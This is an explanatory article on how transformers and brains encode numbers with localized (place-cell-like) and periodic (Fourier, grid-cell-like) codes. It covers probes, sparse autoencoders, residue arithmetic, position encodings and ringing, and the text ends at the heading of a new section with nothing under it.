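# Periodic and Localized Codes for Continuous Quantities in Transformers

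## What it means for a network to encode a quantity

A language model turns the numeral "37" into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. To add 37 to another number or compare it with 40, a later layer has to recover the quantity from that vector. A network encodes a quantity when its activity changes with the value regularly enough for later layers to recover it. Two kinds of code are common both in animal brains and in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In a localized code, each unit responds to one range of values, and the ranges together cover the quantity. In a periodic code, the components cycle through the same values as the quantity grows, usually with several different periods.

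### One number, written three ways

The simplest code for an integer n from 0 to 99 is a single number that grows with n. The network's activity moves one step along a fixed direction each time n increases by one, so the hundred integers lie in order on a line.

A network could encode a number n with a hundred units, where unit i responds most strongly when n = i and more weakly as n moves away, for example following the bell curve exp(−(n − i)²/8). For n = 37, unit 37 responds at 1, units 36 and 38 at 0.88, units 35 and 39 at 0.61, and units 32 and 42 at 0.04. This is a localized code, in which units respond to overlapping ranges of values and the position of peak activity gives the value of n.

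A network can also use a periodic code, which represents n by its angles on several circles. A circle with period T places n at the angle 360°·n/T. This takes two coordinates, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), and the pair is called a Fourier component. With T = 10, the numbers 7, 17, 27 and 37 all land on the same point. They belong to the same residue class, meaning they all leave the remainder 7 when divided by 10. The period-10 circle therefore preserves the last digit but not the tens digit. A circle with period 100 gives each of the hundred values its own point, but neighbouring values are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the period-10 circle. It also puts 99 right beside 0, although they are at opposite ends of the line.

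| Number | Position on the line | Most active bump units | Angle, period 2 | Angle, period 5 | Angle, period 10 | Angle, period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 36, 37, 38 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° |
| 38 | 38 | 37, 38, 39 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 136.8° |
| 47 | 47 | 46, 47, 48 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 169.2° |

Going from 37 to 47 leaves three of the four angles where they were, while the bumps for 37 and 47 hardly overlap.

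A network can also mix these codes. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the numbers 0 to 99 in three language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) as several Fourier components plus one linear component:

[n, cos(2πn/T₁), sin(2πn/T₁), …, cos(2πn/Tₖ), sin(2πn/Tₖ)]

A matrix then maps this list into the model's much larger space of activity. With a single period, the points wind along a screw thread, so the paper calls the structure a helix, and it uses that name for any number of periods. The paper used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. It used numbers only up to 99 so that, in all three models, every answer to an addition problem would be one token, the chunk of text a model processes as a unit.

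### Tuning curves, place cells and grid cells

The vocabulary for comparing such codes comes from neuroscience. A tuning curve plots one unit's response against the value of the quantity it responds to. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines a neuron's tuning curve using its average firing rate as the response. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) recounts the classic example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery that many neurons in a cat's visual cortex change their firing with the position and orientation of an edge, along a bell-shaped curve. In the example above, the tuning curve is a straight ramp for the line code, a single hill for each bump unit, and a wave for each coordinate of a Fourier component.

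Labeling a bump unit by the value at its peak mostly works, but the unit may encode other values better. Its response curve is flat at the peak, so a small change in the value barely changes the response there. Butts and Goldman calculated that a neuron best encodes stimuli on the steep flanks of its curve when noise is low, and stimuli at the peak when noise is higher. With little noise, a unit that peaks at 37 may therefore be best at distinguishing 34 from 35.

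One unit's activity is rarely enough to determine the value. A bump unit, for example, responds equally to a value two below its peak and a value two above. A population code resolves the ambiguity by spreading the quantity over many units with different tuning curves. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Thomas Young, who proposed in 1802 that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor and that every hue corresponds to a mixture of their responses. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues later demonstrated it clearly in neurons. They predicted the direction of a monkey's arm movement by summing the preferred directions of many motor neurons, each weighted by its activity.

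Place cells are the standard example of a localized code. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014), John O'Keefe discovered in 1971 that some nerve cells in the rat's hippocampus were active whenever the animal was at a particular place in a room, and that other cells were active at other places. Grid cells are the standard example of a periodic code. May-Britt and Edvard Moser identified them in 2005 in the nearby entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell is active at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor.

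*The entorhinal grid map is discretized* (2012) used recordings of up to 186 grid cells in a single rat to show that grid cells cluster into a small number of modules, each with its own grid scale and orientation. Within a module, every cell has the same lattice, shifted by a different amount, and the shifts cover all the possible phases (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026, *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*). For a quantity on a line, the lattice reduces to a bump that recurs every T steps. In a transformer, "module" can therefore mean any group of units, or any plane in the space of activity, that shares one period. The period-10 circle is a module in this sense. A set of modules and a set of place cells differ greatly in how much they can hold, and the difference can be calculated.

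### The parts of a transformer

At each layer, a transformer holds one vector of numbers for every token in the text. Such a vector is an activation vector, and the sequence of vectors for one token, from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream. The name fits the way the vectors change. No layer starts afresh; each adds its output to what is already there. Kantamneni and Tegmark write the update as

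hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where h is the vector after layer l, a is the contribution from attention and m the contribution from the MLP, or multilayer perceptron.

Attention consists of several parallel heads, 16 in each layer of GPT-J. A head takes information from the residual streams of earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's stream. In "12 + 37 =", the model has to produce the answer at the last token, so heads must bring the two numbers there. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a wider layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. A rule such as "respond only if the value exceeds 40" needs the nonlinear step.

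### How researchers look for a code

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. It requires no hypothesis about what the vectors encode. Kantamneni and Tegmark applied PCA to GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first component was roughly linear in the number. For 0 to 360, this component jumped sharply at 100, so they inferred that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

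To test whether a vector encodes some property of n, such as its last digit, a researcher can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If the probe succeeds, the property is present in a form that a linear readout can use. A probe can fail because the information is absent or because it is arranged in a way that a linear readout can't use. For example, odd and even digits alternate around the period-10 circle, so no straight cut using that circle alone can sort more than six of the ten digits correctly into odd and even. When the period-2 component is added, one cut can sort all ten correctly.

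A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Testing that requires an intervention, usually activation patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a clean prompt, a + b, and stored the activation vector on the token for a. They then ran it on a corrupted prompt, a′ + b, replaced the vector on a′ with the stored one, and measured how much the model's score for the correct answer to a + b rose. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts. Patching in a vector rebuilt from a formula, such as the helix, instead of the stored vector tests the formula. If the rebuilt vector raises the score almost as much as the stored one, the formula keeps most of the information the model uses for the task.

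### What a spike at period 10 means

People mostly meet the Fourier transform as a tool for signals that vary over time. For number codes, researchers apply it over the value of the number. They line up the vectors x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on up to x(N − 1), and measure how strongly the entries oscillate as the number increases. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, use the discrete Fourier transform

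F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ x(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

where the sum runs over n from 0 to N − 1 and the frequency ν takes the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. The formula multiplies each entry of the vectors by a wave of frequency ν and adds up the products. If the entry rises and falls in step with the wave, the products accumulate, and otherwise they mostly cancel. The squared length of F(ν) is the power at that frequency, summed over all the entries.

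A spike at period T is a visible peak in power at ν = 1/T relative to neighbouring frequencies. A spike at period 10 means that some part of the vector completes a full cycle every ten numbers, so 7, 17 and 27 share something that 8 does not. Kantamneni and Tegmark found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J. They used 360 numbers because 360 has many divisors, and a period that divides N falls exactly on one of the measured frequencies.

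A spike at period T does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainder mod T from the vector. Fu and colleagues proved that some power at period T or its harmonics (the whole-number multiples of its frequency) is necessary for a linear probe to beat chance, but not sufficient. For T = 10, their counterexample places n = r + 10m, where r is the last digit, on a line at the position A·r + B·m. The constant A alone fixes the power at period 10 and its harmonics. As B grows, numbers with the same last digit spread out and mix with the others, and, given enough numbers, the accuracy of the best linear probe falls towards chance while the power stays the same. This also happens in trained networks. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had more power at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a linear probe could not predict the last digit from the LSTM's vectors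 better than chance.

### Sparse autoencoders and the question they raise

All these tools require a researcher to decide in advance which quantity to vary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not, and this is a large part of its appeal. It also deals with an awkward fact about trained networks, which is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The SAE is a small separate network trained to rebuild activation vectors as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large learned dictionary:

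x̂ = W_dec·ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc) + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ the reconstruction. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each unit in the middle is a latent. It has a detector, which is its row of W_enc and its entry in b_enc, and a direction it writes, which is its column of W_dec. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the training loss as

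L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

where f is the list of latent activations and S is a penalty that favours few active latents, often simply the sum of the activations. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Some variants enforce sparsity differently. In the survey of methods by Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, TopK keeps only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero.

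The units of two relatives of the SAE, transcoders and crosscoders, are also called latents. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as a much wider copy of the MLP with a sparse hidden layer. A crosscoder reads from several layers and reconstructs several layers with one shared set of latents. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

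A latent, like a neuron, has a tuning curve, which can be plotted by running the model on every number from 0 to 99 and recording the latent's activation. If the latent fires only from 30 to 40, it looks like a place cell. But a latent can also look like this when the underlying data is just a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle in two dimensions. Each latent fired on one arc, and together the arcs covered the circle, an arrangement known as tiling. Each latent's detector computes a cosine of the angle between the point and the latent's preferred direction, the bias lowers the whole wave, and ReLU cuts off whatever lies below zero, leaving a bump at the top of the cosine.

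Suppose that circle has period 100. Plotted against n, each latent's activation forms a single bump (unless it straddles 99 and 0), although the data consists of one cosine and one sine. A good reconstruction does not settle which description is right either. Tang and colleagues proved, for an idealized version of the loss, that an SAE can reconstruct its data perfectly without recovering any of the directions that generated it. Similarly, Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that the tuning curves of a population of neurons determine the distances between its activity patterns, but quite different sets of tuning curves can produce the same distances. So even if every latent that a researcher finds for a quantity is localized, it does not follow that the model computes with a localized code.

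## What each code can hold and what it makes easy

Suppose a network has to distinguish the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 using units that are either on or off. A localized code with one unit per value needs 1,001 units. A periodic code can do it with 31, split into three modules with periods 7, 11 and 13, where each module has one unit for every possible remainder. The value 500 leaves remainders 3, 5 and 6, so it turns on one unit in each module, and no other value up to 1,000 turns on the same three. The periods are coprime (no two share a factor greater than 1), so by the Chinese remainder theorem the pattern of remainders repeats only after 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 steps.

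The theorem also supplies a recipe for getting the value back from its remainders a, b and c:

n = 715a + 364b + 924c, minus as many 1,001s as fit

Each multiplier leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by its own period and 0 when divided by either of the other two. For 500, the sum is 9,509, and subtracting 9 × 1,001 leaves 500.

| | Remainder, period 7 | Remainder, period 11 | Remainder, period 13 | Decoded value |
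|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value 500 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 500 |
| After adding 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 509 |
| 500 with one remainder misread | 4 | 5 | 6 | 214 |

### Adding, misreading and comparing

To add 9, each module moves its active unit forward 9 places, wrapping round at its own period. In the period-7 module, this is a net move of 2 places, from unit 3 to unit 5. Nothing carries from one module to another, unlike in written addition, where a column that reaches ten carries into the next. The saving is larger when both numbers vary. A network that adds with one detector for every possible pair of active units needs 1,001² detectors, just over a million, with the localized code. With the three modules it needs 7² + 11² + 13² = 339, if sums above 1,000 may start again from 0.

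The same arithmetic makes errors expensive. Raising the first remainder by one adds 715 to the decoded value, which on a cycle of 1,001 is the same as subtracting 286. Misreading 3 as 4 therefore turns 500 into 214. Misreading 3 as 6, a bigger slip in the module, gives 643 and does less damage. In a localized code with overlapping bumps, the activity for 500 closely resembles the activity for 499 and 501, so mild noise moves the estimate by one or two. (The overlap matters. With strictly one unit per value, a stray unit could put the estimate anywhere.)

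Adding modules to a periodic code can make misreadings detectable. Suppose a fourth module has period 17, while the values still stop at 1,000. The four remainders could distinguish 17,017 values, and misreading any one remainder always gives a decoded value above 1,000, which reveals the error. The code now has 48 units, still less than a twentieth of the number the localized code needs.

Remainders make it hard to compare sizes. Seven values leave remainder 5 for period 11 and 6 for period 13: 71, 214, 357, 500, 643, 786 and 929. They are spread evenly over the whole range, so even two correct remainders barely help determine whether the number exceeds 400. In the localized code, adding up the units for values above 400 is enough. Recognising one particular value is also harder with remainders. Adding the three units for 500 gives that value a score of 3, but 28 other values score 2, and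 only a threshold after the sum separates them. Dorrell and Whittington make the general point that a combinatorial code, in which each value has its own combination of shared units, needs a nonlinear readout.

### Coprime periods and nested periods

Burak, Brookings and Fiete proposed in *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system* that rats use this kind of arithmetic to track their position. The measured grid periods ran from about 30 to 70 centimetres, and extrapolation put the largest below 2 metres, which seemed far too short to cover the distances rats travel. A residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders, can cover a range far larger than any of its periods, even when the periods are all similar. Their example uses the periods 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19, which together distinguish 1,007,760 numbers.

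Real grid periods are not coprime whole numbers, and a rat can read each phase only roughly, so Burak and colleagues computed the range numerically. They assumed that each module resolves a fifth of its period, started at position 0, and moved outward until all the phases came back to within that tolerance of their starting values. The range grew exponentially with the number of modules. Twelve modules with periods from 30 to 74 centimetres could cover an area of about 2 by 2 kilometres at a resolution of 6 centimetres. At 5,000 neurons per module, this takes roughly 50,000 neurons, compared with about 10 billion if place cells were used. The phases therefore contain enough information to fix the position, but the calculation does not show whether anything in the brain decodes them over such distances.

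Periods can also work like digits, with each one narrowing the range further. In the numeral 537, the 5 narrows the number to a range of a hundred, the 3 narrows it to a range of ten, and the 7 identifies it exactly. *The Sense of Place* (Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian, 2013) analyses grid cells as a nested code of this type, in which the largest period covers the whole range and each smaller period refines the estimate. In its simplest example, a binary code, every module has two cells and each period is half the one before. Ten such modules, with 20 cells in total, distinguish 1,024 values.

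A nested code is thus a numeral system in some base r, where r is the ratio between successive periods, and Wei and colleagues worked out which base needs the fewest neurons. Each module has to narrow the position to no more than one period of the next module, or the next module's answer will be ambiguous. Covering a period with fields that narrow takes r fields side by side, or d·r cells if d cells overlap at every point. Let R be the ratio of the largest period to the smallest field. Reaching that resolution takes log_r R modules, so the total number of cells is

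N = d · r · log_r R = d · ln R · (r / ln r)

The last factor is smallest at r = e, about 2.72. It is less than 1 per cent above this minimum for base 3, 6 per cent above it for base 2, and 60 per cent above it for base 10. In two dimensions the best ratio is √e, about 1.65, or about 1.4 with a decoder that combines all the modules optimally. Early measurements in rodents gave ratios between 1.4 and 1.7. This agreement is encouraging, but Dorrell and Whittington doubt that there is good evidence for a constant ratio, because recording several modules at once is difficult and other models also fit the measurements.

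Losing a module reduces a residue code's precision at every scale. Without the period-7 module, for example, 500 becomes indistinguishable from 71, 214 and the rest of that list. A nested code loses only fine detail if its smallest period is removed. Burak and colleagues suggested using selective damage to distinguish the two schemes in rats. The equivalent experiment in a network is to delete one period and look at the pattern of errors.

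A small change in the periods can also greatly reduce a residue code's range. *Optimal Population Codes for Space* (Mathis, Herz and Stemmler, 2012) gives an example in which periods of 12 and 17 repeat together only after 204 steps, but periods of 12 and 18 repeat together after 36, their least common multiple.

The helix's periods 2, 5 and 10 have a least common multiple of 10, so together they determine only the last digit. Periods 2 and 5 are already enough for that, and period 10 repeats the same information. The period-100 circle and the linear component have to supply the rest, but they can be quite crude. If the last digit is 7, the candidates are 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on, and a coarse estimate anywhere between 33 and 41 picks out 37. The helix is therefore much more like a nested code than like the 7-11-13 code.

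### Precision when the units are noisy

Counting the patterns a code can form ignores noise, and a rat has to estimate its position from a handful of unreliable spikes. Mathis and colleagues compared grid and place codes with equal numbers of neurons under these conditions. Their measure was Fisher information, which sets a lower limit on the mean squared error of any unbiased estimate: the limit is 1/J, where J is the information. For independent neurons with Poisson noise, the usual model of random spiking,

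J(x) = Σ T · αᵢ′(x)² / αᵢ(x)

where αᵢ is the tuning curve of neuron i, αᵢ′ is its slope and T is the time spent counting spikes. Steep curves are informative. A place cell's curve gets steeper as it narrows, but N cells can only narrow to a width of about 1/N before they leave gaps, so the information grows at best as N². A grid cell repeats its bump, and every bump has steep sides. Its average information grows as 1/λ² when the period λ and the bump width shrink together.

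A single module would still leave the position ambiguous because its code is periodic. In a nested code, the larger periods remove the ambiguity, and each added module multiplies the information by a roughly constant factor, so the information grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A companion paper, *Resolution of Nested Neuronal Representations Can Be Exponential* (Mathis, Herz and Stemmler, 2012), showed that this works only if each period is comfortably larger than the typical error of the estimate from the module before it. Without this margin, Fisher information still predicted an improvement, but the actual decoding error stopped falling.

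Mathis and colleagues also checked the comparison by simulation, giving 100 neurons about a tenth of a second to respond, long enough for a neuron at its peak to fire three spikes on average. They drew 885 grid codes at random, and about three-quarters of these had a smaller error than the best possible place code. Codes with tightly bunched periods did badly. A residue code uses bunched periods to extend its range, so there is a trade-off between range and precision once there is noise.

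This result assumes an idealized setting in which position lies on a line of fixed length, the neurons fire independently with the same peak rate, and the decoder uses every tuning curve to pick the most likely position. Correlated noise would reduce the information, although Mathis and colleagues argue that correlations as strong as those measured in cortex would not remove the exponential growth. A transformer has no spikes, so the closest equivalent of spiking noise is probably interference from other things encoded in the same activation vector, and this interference need not be independent across units.

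Ost and Reynaud-Bouret (2023), in *Neural Coding as a Statistical Testing Problem*, judged codes by how long an observer must watch n neurons to tell two positions apart, rather than by average error. In their simplified model, with positions on a circle and neurons that have two firing rates, place cells can separate positions down to a distance of about 1/n and grid cells down to about 2⁻ⁿ. But with place cells, the observer needs less time when the positions are further apart, because more neurons respond differently to them. One fixed place code achieves near-optimal times over many distances. No one has shown that a grid code can, so place cells may be better when an animal needs to distinguish distant places quickly.

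### Efficiency alone does not favour grid cells

Mathis and colleagues point out a limitation of their comparison between grid and place cells. They assumed periodic modules from the start and compared them with cells that have essentially one field each, but a nested code's precision does not depend on regular spacing. Shifting the individual fields of a module by different amounts would break the periodicity without reducing the resolution.

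Dorrell and Whittington widen the comparison to codes with any arrangement of fields. They find that when neurons are scarce, the most efficient code for position alone uses cells with several irregular fields. Grid cells do worse because two positions that produce the same response in one cell also do so in every other cell of its module, so the other cells cannot help to separate them. Giving each cell its own spacing and orientation, or scattering its fields at random, usually improves the code.

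Grid cells become the best choice when the network must also update its position from its own movement, which neuroscientists call path integration. Dorrell and Whittington optimized non-negative codes for position with few neurons, with and without this requirement. They also varied how the objective rewards separating positions. A linear objective keeps rewarding a code for pushing well-separated positions further apart, while a nonlinear one stops once two positions are distinct enough and so favours codes that separate the pairs still easily confused.

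| Objective | Position only | Position updated by movement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

With more neurons than positions, all four cases gave place cells, as Sengupta and colleagues had already proved for one linear objective. Periodic codes therefore have an advantage when units are few, the readout is nonlinear and the value must be shifted.

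### Why one update rule works everywhere

In the period-7 module, unit 3 is active for 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 997. Adding 9 to any of these numbers activates unit 5 instead, so one fixed set of connections works for all of them. In a place code, the active unit and the step size also determine the next unit, but the code needs a unit for every position.

A cell might have irregular fields at 12, 500 and 830. After a step of 9, the positions are 21, 509 and 839, and there is no reason for another cell to have fields at exactly those positions. The active cell and the step no longer determine which cell should be active next, so the network has to learn a separate successor for each combination of active cells. A grid module avoids this because its cells are shifted copies of one another.

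For a Fourier component, the update rule is a rotation. Moving from n to n + k changes the angle by 2πk/T, and the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum give

cos(2π(n + k)/T) = cos(2πk/T)·cos(2πn/T) − sin(2πk/T)·sin(2πn/T)

sin(2π(n + k)/T) = sin(2πk/T)·cos(2πn/T) + cos(2πk/T)·sin(2πn/T)

Adding k to a number n on a circle of period T multiplies n's two coordinates by a 2 × 2 rotation matrix whose entries depend on k and T but not on n. On the period-10 circle, adding 9 is a turn of 324°, or 36° backwards. It takes 7, at 252°, to 6, at 216°, and 6 is the last digit of 7 + 9 = 16. The numbers 17 and 27 are also at 252°, so the same turn takes them to 216° as well.

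*Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues, 2023) builds a complete arithmetic on this fact. It encodes a number x as a long vector of complex numbers of magnitude 1, whose angles are multiples of x. Multiplying two such vectors entry by entry adds the angles, so it adds the encoded numbers. With periods 3, 5 and 7, the decoder searches among 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 stored patterns to identify one of 105 values. Adding noise to the angles gradually shrank the range of values it could decode reliably. This robustness comes from using vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, so it does not contradict the fragility of the 31-unit example.

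Rotation is also nearly the only option for a linear update. Dorrell and Whittington describe models that require g(x + Δx) = W(Δx)·g(x) at every position x, where g is the vector of activity and W is a matrix that depends only on the step. Two steps in a row must have the same effect as their sum, so W(a)·W(b) = W(a + b). If the activity neither grows without bound nor decays to zero, a suitable choice of axes splits these matrices into parts that change nothing and parts that rotate a plane. Each rotating plane holds one Fourier component. A vector with D entries can hold at most D/2 such planes, so a code with few units can use only a few periods.

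A localized code can meet the same condition if it has enough units. On a ring of 1,001 units, a fixed matrix can also move every unit's activity one place along, and this matrix breaks down into 500 rotations and one constant component. Both codes therefore shift by rotation, but the periodic code uses fewer units because it keeps only a few of the rotations.

Researchers still disagree about whether hexagonal grid cells themselves do the updating. In *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*, Chu, He and colleagues (2026) propose that band cells, which fire along parallel stripes, do it instead. In their simulations, a 225-neuron band-cell circuit tracked position about as precisely as a 900-neuron grid-cell circuit. They then trained networks to preserve distances between positions, without any movement. Networks trained on straight-line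 distance developed hexagonal grids, while those trained on distance measured along two axes, like city blocks, developed bands. *Hexagons all the way down* likewise describes a weak connection between grid cells and path integration in early trained networks.

Dorrell and Whittington acknowledge part of this problem, since some trained networks integrate movement with band-like cells and can do so without their grid cells. The dispute matters less for numbers and dates, because stripes and a hexagonal lattice are the same on a line, and the argument for sharing one update rule applies to both.

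### Position encodings that engineers designed

Transformers have used periodic codes since their invention, because attention on its own ignores the order of the tokens. The original transformer of 2017 adds a fixed vector to each token's input. For a vector with d entries, position n contributes the pairs

sin(n·θᵢ), cos(n·θᵢ), with θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d) and i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

The encoding is a set of Fourier components with periods 2π/θᵢ, ranging from about 6.3 to almost 63,000 tokens. The periods form a geometric series, as in a nested code, but with d = 512 each is only 3.7 per cent longer than the one before. The encoding is therefore far more redundant than the efficient codes that Wei and colleagues derived.

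The dot product of the encodings for positions m and n is the sum of cos((m − n)·θᵢ) over all the sine-cosine pairs. It depends only on the distance between the positions, so it defines a similarity kernel, which gives the similarity of two representations as a function of the difference between their values. The attention layers only partly preserve this dependence on distance, because the learned query and key matrices mix position with token content.

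Rotary position encoding (RoPE) builds the relation directly into attention. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by comparing a query vector q from one with a key vector k from the other. RoPE splits both vectors into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With R(φ) for a rotation by φ, a query at position m and a key at position n have the score

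Σ (R(m·θᵢ)·qᵢ) · (R(n·θᵢ)·kᵢ) = Σ qᵢ · (R((n − m)·θᵢ)·kᵢ)

With RoPE, the attention score between two tokens depends on their positions only through the difference between them, so moving both tokens 100 places along doesn't change the score. RoPE acts only inside the attention scores and adds no position vector to the residual stream. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *GridPE* that major language models such as LLaMA and Qwen use RoPE. They also prove that a finite sum of Fourier components can approximate any similarity function that depends only on displacement, and their construction reduces to RoPE in one dimension.

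For images, the common two-dimensional version rotates half of the entries according to horizontal position and the other half according to vertical position. Chu and colleagues liken it to two sets of band cells at right angles. Its similarity kernel has a cross-shaped ridge, so two patches in the same row count as closer than two patches equally far apart on a diagonal. When Chu and colleagues replaced the two axes with three axes 120° apart and turned these by a different angle in each head, the directional distortion fell more than eightfold and recognition improved on five image datasets.

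### Grid-like encodings that a transformer learned

Engineers chose the periods in these encodings, so they are not evidence that a network would learn a periodic code by itself. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) describes a transformer that learned its position encodings while moving around a two-dimensional map. At each step it received an observation and an action, such as "north", and had to predict the next observation. Going north, east, south and west leads back to the start, so a model that has learned the rules of space can predict what it will see even when it takes a connection for the first time. The transformer trained on many maps with the same square layout but different observations.

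Whittington and colleagues changed the transformer in three ways. Queries and keys depended only on position, and values only on the observations. Attention could reach only earlier steps. Finally, the model computed each position encoding from the last one:

eₜ₊₁ = σ(eₜ·Wₐ)

Here e is the position encoding, Wₐ is a learned matrix for the action a, and σ is an activation function. The matrix for "north" is the same at every location, which is the shared update rule from the theory of grid cells. After training, some entries of the encoding were active in lattices across the map, like grid cells, and others were active in stripes, like band cells. The lattices appeared both with a linear σ and with ReLU.

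The experiment supports the view that networks learn periodic codes when they must update position from movement. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, which have no action-dependent matrices and do not compute each position encoding from the last. Dorrell and Whittington note that earlier models in this line of work had separate modules built into their architecture, so the networks did not always discover the division into modules themselves.

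The same transformer also contained localized units, which arose from comparing its grid-like position encodings with each other. To recall what it had seen at a place, the model compared its current encoding with all the stored ones and passed the scores through a softmax, which turns them into weights that sum to 1 and exaggerates the largest. Whittington and colleagues treated each stored memory as a neuron whose activity is its weight. Each of these neurons was active in one small area of the map, like a place cell, and the locations of these areas changed randomly from one map to the next.

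## When localized and periodic descriptions fit the same curve

In Whittington and colleagues' transformer, comparing periodic position encodings produced units that looked like place cells. Conversely, when every unit in a network responds to one short range of values, PCA on the activity often produces clean sine and cosine waves. These waves look like evidence for a grid-like code, even though no unit responds periodically.

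### Twelve values on a ring

Suppose 12 units encode 12 values arranged on a ring, like the months. Unit i responds with strength 1/√2 (about 0.71) to the values i and i + 1, and not to any others. This is about as localized as an overlapping code can be. The similarity of two values is the dot product of their activity vectors. Each value activates two units, so its similarity to itself is 1. It shares one unit with each neighbour, which gives a similarity of 0.5, and none with any other value, which gives 0.

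These similarities form a 12 × 12 matrix, and its first row is

1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5

In a circulant matrix, each row after the first is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A similarity matrix is circulant whenever the values lie on a ring and similarity depends only on the difference between them.

PCA amounts to finding the eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers (here one per value) that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The wave cos(2πkn/12), which completes k cycles around the ring, is one of them. Applying the matrix to it gives, at position n,

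cos(2πkn/12) + 0.5·cos(2πk(n − 1)/12) + 0.5·cos(2πk(n + 1)/12) = (1 + cos(2πk/12))·cos(2πkn/12)

The shifts to the left and right cancel, leaving the same wave scaled by a constant. This also holds for the sine wave. The eigenvalues are therefore 1 + cos(2πk/12), which gives 2, 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0 for k = 0 to 6. For k from 1 to 5, a sine and a cosine share each eigenvalue and span a plane.

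Nothing in this argument needs the particular numbers 1 and 0.5. For any kernel K(d) on a ring of N values, the waves are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues

λₖ = Σ K(d)·cos(2πkd/N)

where the sum runs over all N differences d. The kernel sets the size of each eigenvalue and has no influence on the shape of the eigenvectors, so narrow bumps, wide bumps and repeating bumps all give the same waves.

PCA usually subtracts the average vector first, which removes the constant pattern k = 0. In the example, the first two components are then the sine and cosine with one cycle around the ring. They account for 37 per cent of the variance, and plotting one against the other gives a perfect circle. The next two have two cycles and account for 30 per cent. Plotting the third component against the value therefore gives a wave of period 6, even though every unit in the network has a single bump.

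### Why a squeezed code rings

A network often has far fewer dimensions available than there are values to represent. Suppose the 12 vectors have to fit into five dimensions. The approximation with the smallest squared error in the similarities keeps the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the constant and the pairs for k = 1 and k = 2. The kernel becomes

K₅(d) = (2 + 3.73·cos(2πd/12) + 3·cos(4πd/12)) / 12

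| Difference between values | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localized code, all dimensions | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Localized code, five dimensions | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Without the faster waves, the central peak is lower and wider. Beyond it, the similarity falls below zero at distances 3 and 4 and then rises again, so that opposite points on the ring are slightly similar. In the full code, the faster waves cancel the slower ones everywhere outside the peak. Removing them leaves ripples, an effect called ringing, which also causes the overshoot near a sharp edge in a signal built from too few waves.

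The position of the ripples depends on how many pairs are kept. Restoring the k = 3 pair gives the code seven dimensions, raises the similarity at distance 4 to 0.05, and lowers the similarity at distance 6 to −0.06. A ripple at distance 6 in the five-dimensional version is therefore not evidence that the code has a period of 6.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used this construction, also cut to five dimensions, to explain ripples they had measured in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also showed that ringing can arise without truncating a matrix. In a simulation, they placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and let each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled closed curve whose similarity matrix had two rings on each side of the main peak. Adding dimensions or narrowing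 the zone of attraction made the curve bend more and strengthened the ringing. In three dimensions, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball. We should therefore expect ringing when many values share a small space and only near neighbours need to be similar.

### A code that does have several periods

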